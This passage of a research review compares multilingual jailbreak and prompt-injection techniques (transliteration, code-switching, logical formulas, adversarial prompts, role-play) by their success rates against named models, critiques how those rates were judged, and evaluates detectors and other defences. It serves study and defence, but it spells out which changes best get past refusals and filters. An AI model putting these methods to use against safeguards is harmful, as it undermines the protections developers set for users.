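Research on prompt injection outside English mostly compares whole languages, so it gives little basis for ranking semantic, formatting, contextual and scenario-based changes within a language. The tutor study comes closest, but its groups contain different attacks rather than altered versions of the same attack. Its disguised-text group also combines transliteration with other kinds of encoding, so the rates for that group do not show the effect of changing the script alone.

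*Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, includes one instruction that mixes Spanish with English and another with invisible characters between the letters. These are contextual and formatting changes. The published examples include no instruction entirely in Spanish to compare with the mixed one.

None of these experiments compares dialect with standard language, or romanised text with the usual script. Nor do they test whether a local detail, such as the name of a Brazilian school authority, makes an injected instruction more effective. Jailbreak results are a poor guide to these questions. Phonetic misspelling can stop a model from recognising a harmful word, but an instruction to recommend rye bread contains no harmful word to hide. Misspelling such an instruction might help it get past a filter but also make the model less likely to follow it.

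To measure these effects, researchers could place the same harmless instruction in Hindi documents in several forms: plain Hindi, a paraphrase, romanised Hindi, and a mixture of Hindi and English. They would also need to give the model each version directly as a user request. If the model cannot follow the romanised instruction even when its user asks, the failure of the romanised injection does not show whether the model can tell its user's instructions from those in a document.

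## Which kinds of change work best

No single kind of change works best in every language and on every model. A fair ranking would test each kind on the same requests and models and score the replies the same way. Two studies come close to this, though neither includes role-play or persuasion. *Minionese* compares plain translation with a semantic change (translationese), a formatting change (transliteration) and a contextual change (code-switching). Atil and colleagues compare plain requests with logical formulas (a semantic change) and with an adversarial prompt, which surrounds the request with text designed to prevent a refusal.

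### Translation, translationese, transliteration and code-switching

Ifebi and colleagues made four versions of each of their 385 harmful requests, and of the matching harmless ones, in each of 18 languages, for a total of 55,440 prompts. For transliteration, they wrote the translated request in Latin letters, or in Cyrillic letters for Romance languages such as French. For code-switching, they kept the English sentence and translated only the words that made it harmful. WildGuard, a model trained for safety moderation, labelled which replies from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B were refusals. All remaining coherent replies counted as successful attacks.

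The table gives the success rates that Ifebi and colleagues highlight at each resource level.

| Resource level | Translation | Translationese | Transliteration | Code-switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (such as Chinese and French) | Average about 8% (Llama) | – | Chinese 97% (Llama); French 0% (Aya, Qwen) | – |
| Mid-high (such as Korean and Arabic) | Korean 14% (Aya) | Korean 51% (Aya) | Korean 98% (Aya), 99% (Llama); Arabic 84% (Aya) | – |
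| Mid-low (such as Hindi and Swahili) | Hindi 15% (Llama); Swahili 95% (Aya), 96% (Qwen) | Hindi 48% (Llama) | Hindi 99% (Llama) | – |
| Low (such as Yoruba, Zulu and Guarani) | Average about 80% (Llama), 55% (Qwen), 35% (Aya) | – | Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic 0% (Aya, Qwen) | Yoruba 82%, Zulu 85%, Guarani 46% (Llama); 62%, 62%, 42% (Aya) |

Korean and Hindi give the clearest comparison. In both, the models refused most of the translated requests, about half of the translationese requests and almost none of the romanised ones. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that repeated translation makes the phrasing more natural, which makes the harm harder to detect. But they also describe translationese as text with the marks of machine translation, which conflicts with that explanation. Some requests may instead have lost their harmful aim during repeated translation.

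Ifebi and colleagues report that the success rate of code-switching varied less between resource levels than the rates of the other attacks, and conclude that it was the strongest attack in the lowest-resource languages. That may be true of Aya, but on Llama plain translation did better than code-switching in both Yoruba (100% vs. 82%) and Zulu (97% vs. 85%).

### Problems with the Minionese rates

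Counting every non-refusal as a success probably inflates the transliteration rates most. A coherence filter removed replies that were very short, garbled or in an unexpected language, but it kept fluent replies that misunderstood the request or only translated it. In Al Ghanim and colleagues' test, GPT-4 failed to refuse most requests in Arabic written with Latin letters, but gave unsafe answers to at most 12.1%. Aya's 84% success rate for romanised Arabic could likewise be much higher than its rate of unsafe answers.

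The same problem affects translation. Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 96% of the Swahili requests in *Minionese*. Atil and colleagues tested the same model on Swahili requests from the same source, and their judge found unsafe answers to 36% of them. The two studies used different translations and judges, but many of the successes in *Minionese* may have been useless to an attacker.

Code-switching can also make an attack look successful when it isn't. If the harmful words are in Yoruba, the remaining English may still read as an ordinary request, perhaps for a letter. A model that ignored the Yoruba could write a harmless letter and be counted as jailbroken. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out another gap in an 18-language design of this kind, which never keeps the sensitive words in English while translating the rest. With a harmless request, the design would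 test "a recipe for pan casero" but not "una receta de home-made bread". It therefore can't show whether an attack works because the sensitive words are foreign or because the sentence mixes languages.

The rates of 0% are even harder to believe. Qwen's rate fell from 75% to 0% in Yoruba and from 90% to 0% in Scottish Gaelic after romanisation, but both languages already use Latin letters, so romanising them should change little except accents and other marks. An error in converting the text or scoring the replies seems more likely than Qwen refusing every prompt because of such a small change.

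Ifebi and colleagues also report that transliteration put the attack success rate on Qwen below its English baseline, by 38 points in Yoruba, 44 in Scottish Gaelic and 48 in Russian. If the Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic rates were both 0%, these figures cannot refer to the same baseline, because the English rate would have to be 38% for one and 44% for the other. The Russian figure requires an English rate of at least 48%, because a success rate cannot be negative. All three implied baselines are far above the 0.6% that Atil and colleagues measured for Qwen on plain English requests from AdvBench, which was also the source of the requests in *Minionese*.

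Another summary figure is difficult to reconcile with the detailed rates. Ifebi and colleagues classify Aya as complying in 95% of the lowest tier's combinations of language and attack, but the detailed rates average 35% for translation and are 0% for two of the romanised languages.

The results still support the conclusion that romanisation sharply reduces refusals by small models in languages that normally use another script. They do not show how often it produces harmful answers, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that romanising South Asian text lowered their measured jailbreak rate. Ifebi and colleagues could help to settle this with the replies they already collected to the harmless requests. The share that answered the romanised question would show how well each model understood it.

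### Logical formulas and an adversarial prompt

Atil and colleagues counted only unsafe answers, which makes their rates easier to interpret. They tested six models in ten languages. For the logical formulas, they translated the names in each English formula into the other languages. The adversarial prompt adds rules against refusing and a string that an automated search had tuned to make GPT-4o begin its answer by agreeing.

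The table gives the unsafe rates on HarmBench for plain requests, logical formulas and the adversarial prompt, in that order.

| Language | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4%, 61%, 15% | 6%, 6%, 0% | 13.5%, 66.5%, 47.5% |
| German | 3%, 58%, 30.5% | 2.5%, 2.5%, 30.5% | 14%, 60.5%, 23.5% |
| Arabic | 5.5%, 65%, 17% | 2%, 11.5%, 8% | 13.5%, 50%, 79.5% |
| Turkish | 6%, 54%, 5% | 5%, 16%, 44% | 28%, 59.5%, 92% |
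| Bengali | 8%, 63%, 82% | 1.5%, 8.5%, 13% | 38%, 44.5%, 87.5% |
| Swahili | 5.5%, 62%, 37.5% | 6%, 29.5%, 47.5% | 33%, 58%, 85.5% |
| Telugu | 4%, 54.5%, 38.5% | 2.5%, 6%, 16% | 49.5%, 27%, 81.5% |

Which attack works better depends on the language and the model. On GPT-4o, the model for which the adversarial prompt had been tuned, the formulas worked better in nine of the ten languages, including English (61% to 15%). The prompt worked better only in Bengali (82% to 63%). On Llama-70B, the formulas worked better in English, German and Spanish, and the prompt worked better in the other seven languages. On the three smaller models, the prompt worked better in all ten.

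Replacing the names in a formula with synonyms changed GPT-4o's HarmBench rates by 6 to 30 points, depending on the language. The change in Bengali was 25.5 points, more than the 19-point difference between the two attacks. But the prompt also had the higher rate in Bengali on AdvBench, 92.5% compared with 45.4%, and the synonyms changed the rate there by only 13 points. The reversal in Bengali is therefore probably real, though smaller differences between languages may depend on the choice of words.

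### Why an attack can work better in a high-resource language

Atil and colleagues conclude that models are safer in high-resource languages when given plain requests, but more vulnerable to attacks. They suggest that models interpret unusual prompts better in languages they know well, but that their safety training does not cover such prompts.

This can happen without weaker safeguards in English. A harmful answer requires the model both to avoid refusing and to produce an answer that addresses the request:

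success rate = share of requests not refused × share of those replies that give a harmful answer

The table applies this to invented figures for English and Telugu.

| | Plain request | Request with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5% × 100% = 5% | 95% × 95% = 90% |
| Telugu | 60% × 70% = 42% | 95% × 60% = 57% |

In this example, English is much safer for plain requests because the model refuses nearly all of them. The attack removes most refusals in both languages. Success then depends mainly on how well the model understands the request and writes an answer. The model does both better in English, so English looks less safe under attack.

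If poor comprehension caused the reversal, the reversal should be strongest in models that are bad at low-resource languages. The next table uses Atil and colleagues' HarmBench results to test this. For each model, it shows the average unsafe rate in the four high-resource languages and in the three low-resource ones, both calculated here from the individual rates. It also shows the model's accuracy in English and in Swahili on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would score 25%.

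| Model | Accuracy, English → Swahili | Plain, high → low | Formulas, high → low | Adversarial prompt, high → low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 75% | 4.1% → 3.3% | 8.4% → 14.7% | 22.5% → 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | 87% → 73% | 4.1% → 5.8% | 56.1% → 59.8% | 21.4% → 52.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81% → 59% | 11.0% → 40.2% | 60.1% → 43.2% | 42.9% → 84.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% → 40% | 10.8% → 49.7% | 64.5% → 37.5% | 92.9% → 71.2% |
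| Qwen2.5-14B | 79% → 39% | 3.8% → 30.2% | 53.5% → 38.5% | 97.3% → 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% → 35% | 14.1% → 36.3% | 69.5% → 27.2% | 94.9% → 72.0% |

The pattern fits the comprehension explanation well. Both attacks weakened in low-resource languages on the three models that scored 40% or less in Swahili. Neither weakened on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, which scored above 70%. Llama-70B fell in between: the formulas weakened, but the adversarial prompt became much stronger. The claim that high-resource languages are more vulnerable is therefore true mainly of weaker models.

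The models seem to have trouble understanding the altered request rather than the language as a whole. In Telugu, all four downloadable models gave unsafe answers more often to plain requests than to the same requests written as formulas in formal logic. They understood ordinary Telugu well enough to answer harmful questions, but apparently struggled with the formulas. Marx and Dunaiski saw a similar pattern with conversational attacks. These succeeded least often in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where the models more often gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies.

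Some results suggest that safeguards work better in English. Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to the adversarial prompt 44% of the time in Turkish and never in English. In one published example, it refused a request in English and noted what the user was trying to obtain, but answered the same request in Turkish. Its training may have taught it to recognise this kind of attack mainly in English. Comprehension doesn't explain the difference, because the model could read both versions.

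The comparison between models is still indirect. Six models are a small sample, and the general knowledge test did not cover Telugu. The results also don't separate refusals from misunderstandings, because they include no counts of invalid replies.

### Disagreements between automated judges and people

Most of these rates depend on an automated judge, and its errors can change a ranking. If a judge misses some harmful answers and wrongly flags some safe ones, then:

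measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of harmful answers missed) + (1 − true rate) × share of safe answers flagged

Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time in each of two languages, and the judge never flags safe answers but misses 10% of harmful ones in the first language and 40% in the second. It would report success rates of 36% and 24%. The attacks would look less effective in the second language only because the judge misses more of the harmful answers.

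*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated judge with human reviewers in ten languages. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the exercise with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants tested two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on up to 699 prompts per language. The prompts included 251 jailbreaks or prompt injections, and the rest covered privacy, intellectual property and crime.

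The judge disagreed with the human reviewers most often in Japanese (18.9% of replies), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin Chinese (10.6%). The rate was 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili.

The amount of text available in a language was a poor guide to the judge's reliability. Japanese has far more text than Kiswahili, but the judge was much less reliable in Japanese. The Cantonese figure is not fully comparable because that test contained no jailbreak prompts. In every language except English and Cantonese, jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreement, so judges may be least reliable on the replies that matter when comparing attacks.

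The most common cause of disagreement was replies that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content, which the judge often accepted. If this explained all the Japanese disagreements, the judge would have underestimated the share of unacceptable replies by 18.9 points. Judges can also err in the other direction. In Mondal and colleagues' test of persuasion, the judge counted slightly more successes than people did.

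Vij and colleagues found that safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest of the five categories. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. The results do not help to rank the kinds of change, because the study did not separate them by type of attack and combined the developer's instructions and the user's message in a single prompt. The results also come from only one run per language, with few reviewers for most languages.

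Agreement figures from different studies are hard to compare because they measure different things. Raw agreement can look high when nearly all replies are safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a judge and a reviewer each label 90% of replies safe at random, they will agree 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 91% would then give a kappa of only 0.5.

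Mondal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 to 0.84 in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi when the only labels were safe and unsafe. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for 12 South Asian languages, reports a kappa of about 0.64 for GPT-4o as a judge, but it used four labels (safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous), which allow more disagreement. Deciding whether a reply is unsafe may be fairly reliable in these languages even if the finer distinctions are not.

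Using several judges can help. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used the majority vote of three models and found about 94% agreement with human labels. Its sample had equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies in each language, so correct labels on a large number of safe replies could not mask errors on rare harmful ones. But agreement may be high on average and still be low in some languages. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of whether models spread misinformation, judges typically agreed with people more than 85% of the time but did notably worse in Igbo.

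*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges also disagree strongly about what counts as safe, even when the replies are in English. One judge marked most replies in a category of professional advice as unsafe because it counted any such advice from a model as wrong. Translating replies into English therefore cannot remove every error.

Few researchers check for these problems across languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched a large archive of computational linguistics papers and found 650 on automated judges. Only 33 of these used the judges to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings, and most of the 33 relied on a single judge.

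The source of a translation can matter as much as the judge. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) reports that attacks in Russian succeeded against Qwen3-4B 23.8% of the time when a language model translated the requests and 13.2% when Google did. This evidence is weak because four of the seven rows for Qwen are identical to those for a Llama model, which suggests a copying error. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the source made no difference in Russian or Chinese.

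### How useful the answers are

An attack can obtain an answer and still make that answer worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, call this loss the jailbreak tax. A judge may not notice it, because recognising an error in dangerous instructions takes expertise. The researchers avoided this difficulty by making models refuse harmless maths and biology questions with known answers, then using jailbreaks to get past the refusals. They measured the tax as:

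jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after a successful jailbreak) / normal accuracy

For example, Llama-3.1-70B normally answered 93.9% of a set of school maths problems correctly. One attack, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, reduced accuracy by 91% in relative terms, so only about 8% of the answers it obtained were correct. Filling the prompt with many examples of answered questions had little effect on accuracy. Across the eight attacks, the success rate did not predict how much accuracy fell.

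Translation was one of the eight, with Chinese, Serbian and Swahili as the test languages. It reduced Llama-70B's accuracy on the hardest maths problems from 44.5% to below 27%, a relative drop of more than 40%. Part of this loss may come from the language alone, because a model that is worse at maths in Swahili would make more mistakes there even if it had no refusals to get past. Researchers could separate the effects by measuring the original model's accuracy on the translated questions.

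An attack with a lower success rate can be more useful if its tax is also lower. Suppose a model normally answers every question correctly. An attack that succeeds 80% of the time with a tax of 50% yields correct answers to 40% of requests, while one that succeeds 50% of the time with a tax of 10% yields correct answers to 45%.

This matters most for changes that make a request harder to read, such as romanisation, heavy misspelling and logical formulas. Nikolić and colleagues did not test any of these outside English. Their largest losses were in maths, where one mistake can spoil an answer. The loss may be much smaller when the request is for a short piece of propaganda. When they relied on Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safeguards instead of teaching a model to refuse maths, the largest loss was 26%.

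### Results published by developers

System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, could extend these comparisons to models that outside researchers have barely tested. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 on single harmful requests, but the test was only in English. Anthropic tested the later Claude Mythos Preview in seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian) and found minimal differences between them. This is consistent with the low rates for plain translation on other recent commercial models, although none of the seven is among the lowest-resource languages in *Minionese*.

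A high rate of harmless responses to plain harmful requests is a weak guide to a model's resistance under attack. In Atil and colleagues' test, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 4% of plain English requests and to 61% of the same requests written as formulas. The same caution applies to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which again reports high harmless response rates on single harmful requests.

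The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that results be reported separately by language, dialect or script, type of harm and method of attack. It also advises developers to validate automated judges in each language. If developers did this, readers could compare, for example, romanised Hindi with standard Hindi on a current model.

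### Comparing the evidence for each kind

The table gives the best available estimates for each kind of change. It is not a ranking, because the studies used different requests, models and judges. Unless otherwise noted, an effect is the change in success rate compared with plain requests in the same language. Confidence refers to the effect's direction and rough size.

| Kind of change | Study | Languages | Models | Effect | Confidence |
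|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic: logical formulas | Atil and colleagues | Ten, from English to Telugu | GPT-4o and four downloadable models | Up 40 to 60 points on GPT-4o; down in Telugu on the downloadable models | Medium, because synonyms alone shift the rates |
| Semantic: translationese | Ifebi and colleagues | Korean and Hindi | Aya-8B in Korean, Llama-8B in Hindi | 37 and 33 points more requests not refused | Low, because harmless replies count as successes |
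| Semantic: local details | Choi and colleagues; Lee and colleagues | Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer | Four small models; 14 mostly large ones | Up 9 points on average in one study; lower risk scores in Korean in the other | Medium that the method of adaptation matters; low for the general direction |
| Formatting: transliteration | Al Ghanim and colleagues | Arabic | GPT-4 | Refusals down 59 to 78 points; unsafe answers up 1 to 10 points | High for fewer refusals; medium for the small rise in harm |
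| Formatting: phonetic misspelling | Aswal and Jaiswal | Hindi mixed with English | GPT-4o mini and three small models | Compared with the same mixture spelled normally, up 25 and 29 points on two models, down 6 and 10 on the others | Medium, from one language pair |
| Contextual: ten languages in one request | Yoo and colleagues | English and nine others | Six older models | Up 4 points on average compared with Javanese alone | Low, because another single language might do as well |
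| Contextual: adversarial prompt | Atil and colleagues | Ten, from English to Telugu | GPT-4o and three small downloadable models | From 1 point down to 74 up on GPT-4o; up 10 to 98 points on the small models | High for small models; medium for GPT-4o |
| Contextual: several turns | Marx and Dunaiski | Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu | Seven commercial models | Average success of 46% to 69%, with no matching single-message baseline | Medium that the attacks work; low for the added effect |
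| Scenario-based: persuasion | Mondal and colleagues | Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi | Three small models | Up 11 to 39 points | Medium, because the rewrites also added local details |
| Scenario-based: role-play | Ford and colleagues | Mexican Spanish | Four commercial models | Probably weaker than in English; no plain baseline | Low for the size of the drop |

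## Defences against perturbed text in many languages

Suppose a bakery wants its chatbot to keep its sourdough recipe secret, and a filter blocks English messages that ask for it. Customers can still ask in Hindi, in Hindi typed in Latin letters, in a mixture of Hindi and English, or as part of a story. The bakery's developers could respond in four ways:

- restore standard spelling and script before the filter checks a message
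- translate the message into English before the filter checks it
- train a detector on attacks in many languages
- train the chatbot to refuse in every language in which it can answer.

The table shows what each kind of change demands of these defences.

| Defence | Semantic change | Formatting change | Contextual change | Scenario-based change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring spelling and script | Leaves new wording and local details as they are | Must guess the intended word | Must identify the language of each word | Leaves the story or appeal as it is |
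| Translating into English | Must preserve the meaning of dialect, slang and local names | Must read the altered text | Must handle every language in the mixture | Carries the story into English, where the filter still has to recognise it |
| Multilingual detector | Must connect unfamiliar words with a known aim | Needs examples in altered spelling and scripts | Needs mixed examples and access to earlier turns | Must distinguish harmful stories from ordinary ones |
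| Safety training | Needs knowledge of local harms | Must link altered words with refusal | Must hold over several turns | Must depend on what the answer would reveal |

### Detection rates and false alarms

A detector's detection rate, or recall, is the share of attacks that it flags. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Many researchers report precision instead:

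precision = attacks flagged / (attacks flagged + harmless messages flagged)

They often combine precision and recall into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector flags 97% of attacks and 2% of harmless messages. In a test with 1,000 of each, it flags 970 attacks and 20 harmless messages, so its precision is 98%. If only 100 of a service's 10,000 messages are attacks, it flags 97 attacks and 198 harmless messages, and its precision is 33%. The false alarm rate is therefore a better guide to how a filter would affect ordinary users.

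### Restoring standard spelling and script

Al Ghanim and colleagues came closest to testing this defence. They told GPT-4 to convert accented Arabic transliteration into standard Arabic and then into English before answering, and it gave far fewer unsafe answers. Because the instruction included translation, the result doesn't show how much the change of script helped by itself. Accented transliteration is also easier to convert back to Arabic script than everyday Arabizi, which people spell in many different ways.

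Spelling correction requires guessing what the writer meant. If a program changes a misspelled sensitive word into a common harmless one, the filter will miss the request, but the model may still interpret the original correctly. Checking both the original and corrected text would avoid this problem but cause more false alarms.

### Translating into English before checking

Lemofouet and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bell and colleagues in which translating text into English before classifying it worked better than using multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. The task was to detect toxic language, so the result may not hold for jailbreaks.

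Translating prompts can help an English filter by removing misspellings, unusual scripts and language mixing, but it can also remove evidence of harm. In Egyptian Arabic, "aish" means both "bread" and "life". If a customer asks a bakery's chatbot for the secret of its aish, the translation might ask for the secret of life. The filter would pass it, and the chatbot might interpret the original correctly and reveal the recipe. Sending the chatbot the translation as well would remove this mismatch, but ordinary users would get answers to the wrong question whenever the translation was wrong.

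Lemofouet and colleagues also cite work on Hindi in which standard machine translation corrupted code, formulas and web addresses. A filter that reads translated text could therefore receive a damaged version of a request written as a logical formula, or of an injected instruction that contains a link.

Translating inputs into English leaves role-play and persuasion largely intact. In Hofman and colleagues' test, it closed only about half of the gap between agents' resistance to attacks in English and in other languages.

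### A detector trained on eleven languages

In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built MLJailDe, a small detector that checks prompts before they reach the model. They began with 540 English prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and had a language model translate them into ten languages, including Bengali, Burmese, Javanese and Swahili. They kept a translation only if its meaning survived translation back into English and, for jailbreaks, if it also produced a harmful reply. The final training set had 1,239 jailbreaks and 2,232 harmless prompts.

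MLJailDe represents each prompt as a list of 128 numbers. Training moves jailbreaks in different languages closer together and away from harmless prompts. For two jailbreaks i and p, the training penalty is:

penalty = −log [exp(s(i, p) / 0.1) / Σ exp(s(i, j) / 0.1)]

Here s is the cosine similarity of two prompts, which is 1 when their lists point in the same direction. The sum covers every other prompt j in the training batch. Suppose a batch contains a Bengali jailbreak, a Swahili jailbreak and a harmless Bengali prompt. If the Bengali jailbreak has a similarity of 0.8 to the Swahili one and 0.6 to the harmless prompt, the penalty is 0.13. If the two similarities are swapped, the penalty rises to 2.13. Training therefore discourages the detector from grouping prompts by language.

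Jiang and colleagues say that MLJailDe learns the intention behind a jailbreak, but it is trained on only two classes, jailbreak and harmless. It does not learn to group requests for the same kind of harm.

The test used 30 jailbreaks and 30 harmless prompts in English, plus translations of each into the ten other languages, for 660 prompts in total. The false alarm rates below are this report's calculations from the published precision and recall.

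| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| MLJailDe, best run | 97.3% | 0.3% |
| MLJailDe, average of five runs | 96.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5, asked whether the prompt is safe | 99.7% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked the same | 100% | 17% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 28.5% | 2% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise MLJailDe's best run, which has an F1 of 98.5%, but the average across runs is 97.3%. They also tested it on languages it had not been trained on, leaving out one of the ten at a time. It detected at least 93% of jailbreaks in nine of these languages and 83% (25 of 30) in Burmese.

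These results are promising but come from only 30 different attacks. The best F1 comes from the point in training when MLJailDe scored highest on the test set. After two more passes through the training data, its false alarm rate was about 18%. A developer choosing when to stop training without seeing the test results might end up with a worse detector.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the translated examples rather than from grouping jailbreaks across languages. With ordinary training, the same underlying model detected 47.3% of jailbreaks when it learned only from English and 97.0% when it learned from the multilingual set. Its F1 with the multilingual set was 96.8%, close to MLJailDe's average.

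MLJailDe may also miss attacks that appear late in a long prompt. It reads at most 512 tokens, but the test prompts averaged 1,526.

### Comparing messages with known attacks

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* describes a filter that needs no training of its own. It stores 13,811 English attacks as a "codebook". An existing multilingual model converts each attack and each incoming message into a list of 1,024 numbers, which should be similar for texts with similar meanings in different languages. The filter scores a message x by its closest match:

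score(x) = highest cosine similarity between x and any stored attack

It blocks the message if the score reaches a set threshold. If the codebook contained "Tell me the secret sourdough recipe", a close Russian translation should score highly, but a story about a baker's apprentice might not.

The researchers tested English prompts and translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic on four datasets. The table gives detection rates with the threshold set so that about 1% of harmless prompts raise false alarms.

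| Dataset | English | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection-safety, also the source of the codebook | 25.6% | 20.1% to 22.8% |
| Safe-guard-prompt-injection | 91.9% | 78.5% to 87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0% to 21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 4.5% to 6.4% |

The filter's performance depended much more on the dataset than on the language. It worked well on the second dataset, where many attacks follow familiar templates, but missed most of the more varied requests in JailbreakBench and Aegis. On Aegis, it did slightly better on translations than on English. Its main weakness is therefore unfamiliar attacks, which suggests that local adaptation or a new story could get past it even in English.

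The headline claim that the filter removed 96.2% of successful jailbreaks on the first dataset is misleading. At a 1% false alarm rate, the filter detected only about a quarter of attacks or fewer. The published counts imply that only 4 to 14 of 500 harmful prompts got through in the translated tests, so the threshold must have been much looser than the one that gives a 1% false alarm rate. The researchers used a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages, but keeping false alarms near 1% on this dataset required 0.73 to 0.79. In a separate test with the full codebook, the filter flagged 29% to 80% of harmless prompts, depending on the language and translation method.

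Adding more attacks to the codebook does not solve this problem. Each new entry can raise a message's highest similarity to any entry but never lower it, so a larger codebook catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages, unless the threshold rises too. Expanding the codebook from a quarter of its size to the full set raised detection in English from 95% to 98%, but it also raised false alarms from 63% to 80%.

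### Romanised and mixed text

Neither of these tests included romanised or mixed-language text. *BanglaShield* provides better evidence because it presents the same prompts in Bangla script, in Latin letters and mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts each detector missed.

| Detector | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
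| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| BanglaShield's own classifier | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The multilingual detectors PolyGuard and IndicGuard both missed about twice as many unsafe prompts after romanisation, while mixing languages made little difference. Training a detector on translations therefore doesn't ensure that it can recognise the same language in Latin letters. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer romanised prompts, but still more than half.

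The BanglaShield classifier was trained on all three forms of the prompts, which probably explains much of its consistency. Its underlying model had also been trained on transliterated text. But its very low miss rates may not hold in ordinary use. Of the 698 harmless test prompts, 576 came from negative product reviews that the researchers had turned into customer requests using fixed templates. A classifier could learn to recognise these templates and treat most other text as unsafe.

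Romanisation does not always make classification less reliable. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, reports that models gave more consistent results on romanised Urdu and on mixed Urdu and English than on Urdu script. However, it compares different datasets, and the mixed-language one is labelled for emotion instead of harm. *BanglaShield*'s comparison is more reliable because only the form of each prompt changes.

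*PolyRoute* (2026) found a similar problem outside safety, in a task that sorts messages by the decision they require. A multilingual classifier was 16.1 percentage points more accurate than an English-based one on text in its usual script. On 156 romanised or mixed messages, it was 5.1 points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The multilingual classifier did worst on Arabizi, where it scored 73% and the English-based one scored 88%.

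### Self-checking and reply filters

Atil and colleagues tested two defences against logical formulas and the adversarial prompt. One was an instruction telling the model to check that its own reply was safe. The table shows the unsafe rate on HarmBench before and after they added this instruction. The "after" rates are calculated here from the published percentage improvements.

| Model | Formulas, English | Formulas, Bengali | Adversarial prompt, English | Adversarial prompt, Bengali |
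|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% → 20% | 63% → 15.5% | 15% → 0.5% | 82% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% → 0% | 8.5% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 13% → 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.5% → 53.5% | 44.5% → 28.5% | 47.5% → 84.5% | 87.5% → 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% → 67% | 50.5% → 24.5% | 99% → 97.5% | 85.5% → 79% |

Self-checking worked best on GPT-4o and Claude. It hardly helped Qwen against the adversarial prompt, and it made Llama-70B much less safe in English. Atil and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit more because they follow instructions better. That may explain Qwen's results, but not why Llama-70B became less safe.

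Some extreme percentages reflect very few replies. Claude's unsafe rate for German formulas rose by 200%, but only from 5 to 15 replies out of 200. In Telugu, self-checking reduced the unsafe rate for formulas to zero on all three smaller models. The models may have refused the requests, or they may have given more invalid replies, which Atil and colleagues did not count as unsafe. All the requests were harmful, so the test does not show whether self-checking makes models refuse harmless ones.

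The other defence was a classifier that checks replies. Atil and colleagues trained it on Qwen2.5-7B's replies to plain requests in ten languages, treating invalid replies as unsafe. The table gives results for one of the best configurations on each set of replies.

| Replies tested | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain requests | 87% | 92% |
| Five other models, plain requests | 55% | 89% |
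| All six models, formulas | 78% | 99% |
| All six models, adversarial prompt | 89% | 89% |

The classifier did worst on other models' replies to plain requests, where nearly half of the replies it flagged were safe. This could be because these models gave fewer unsafe replies than Qwen, which would lower precision even if the false alarm rate stayed the same.

The classifier may have done well on replies to attacks partly because it was trained on Qwen's replies to requests from the same set of 200, so it might do worse on new topics. The scores in the table are also among the best of 18 configurations on each test, so a developer who had to choose one configuration in advance might get worse results.

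A model can also act as its own input filter by classifying each request before answering it. In *BanglaShield*, this reduced harmful compliance by only about five percentage points.

### Training refusals across languages

Safety training can avoid the need for a separate filter. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, describe a method that uses a model's safety behaviour in English as a target for other languages. They measure how strongly the model favours a safe reply over an unsafe one:

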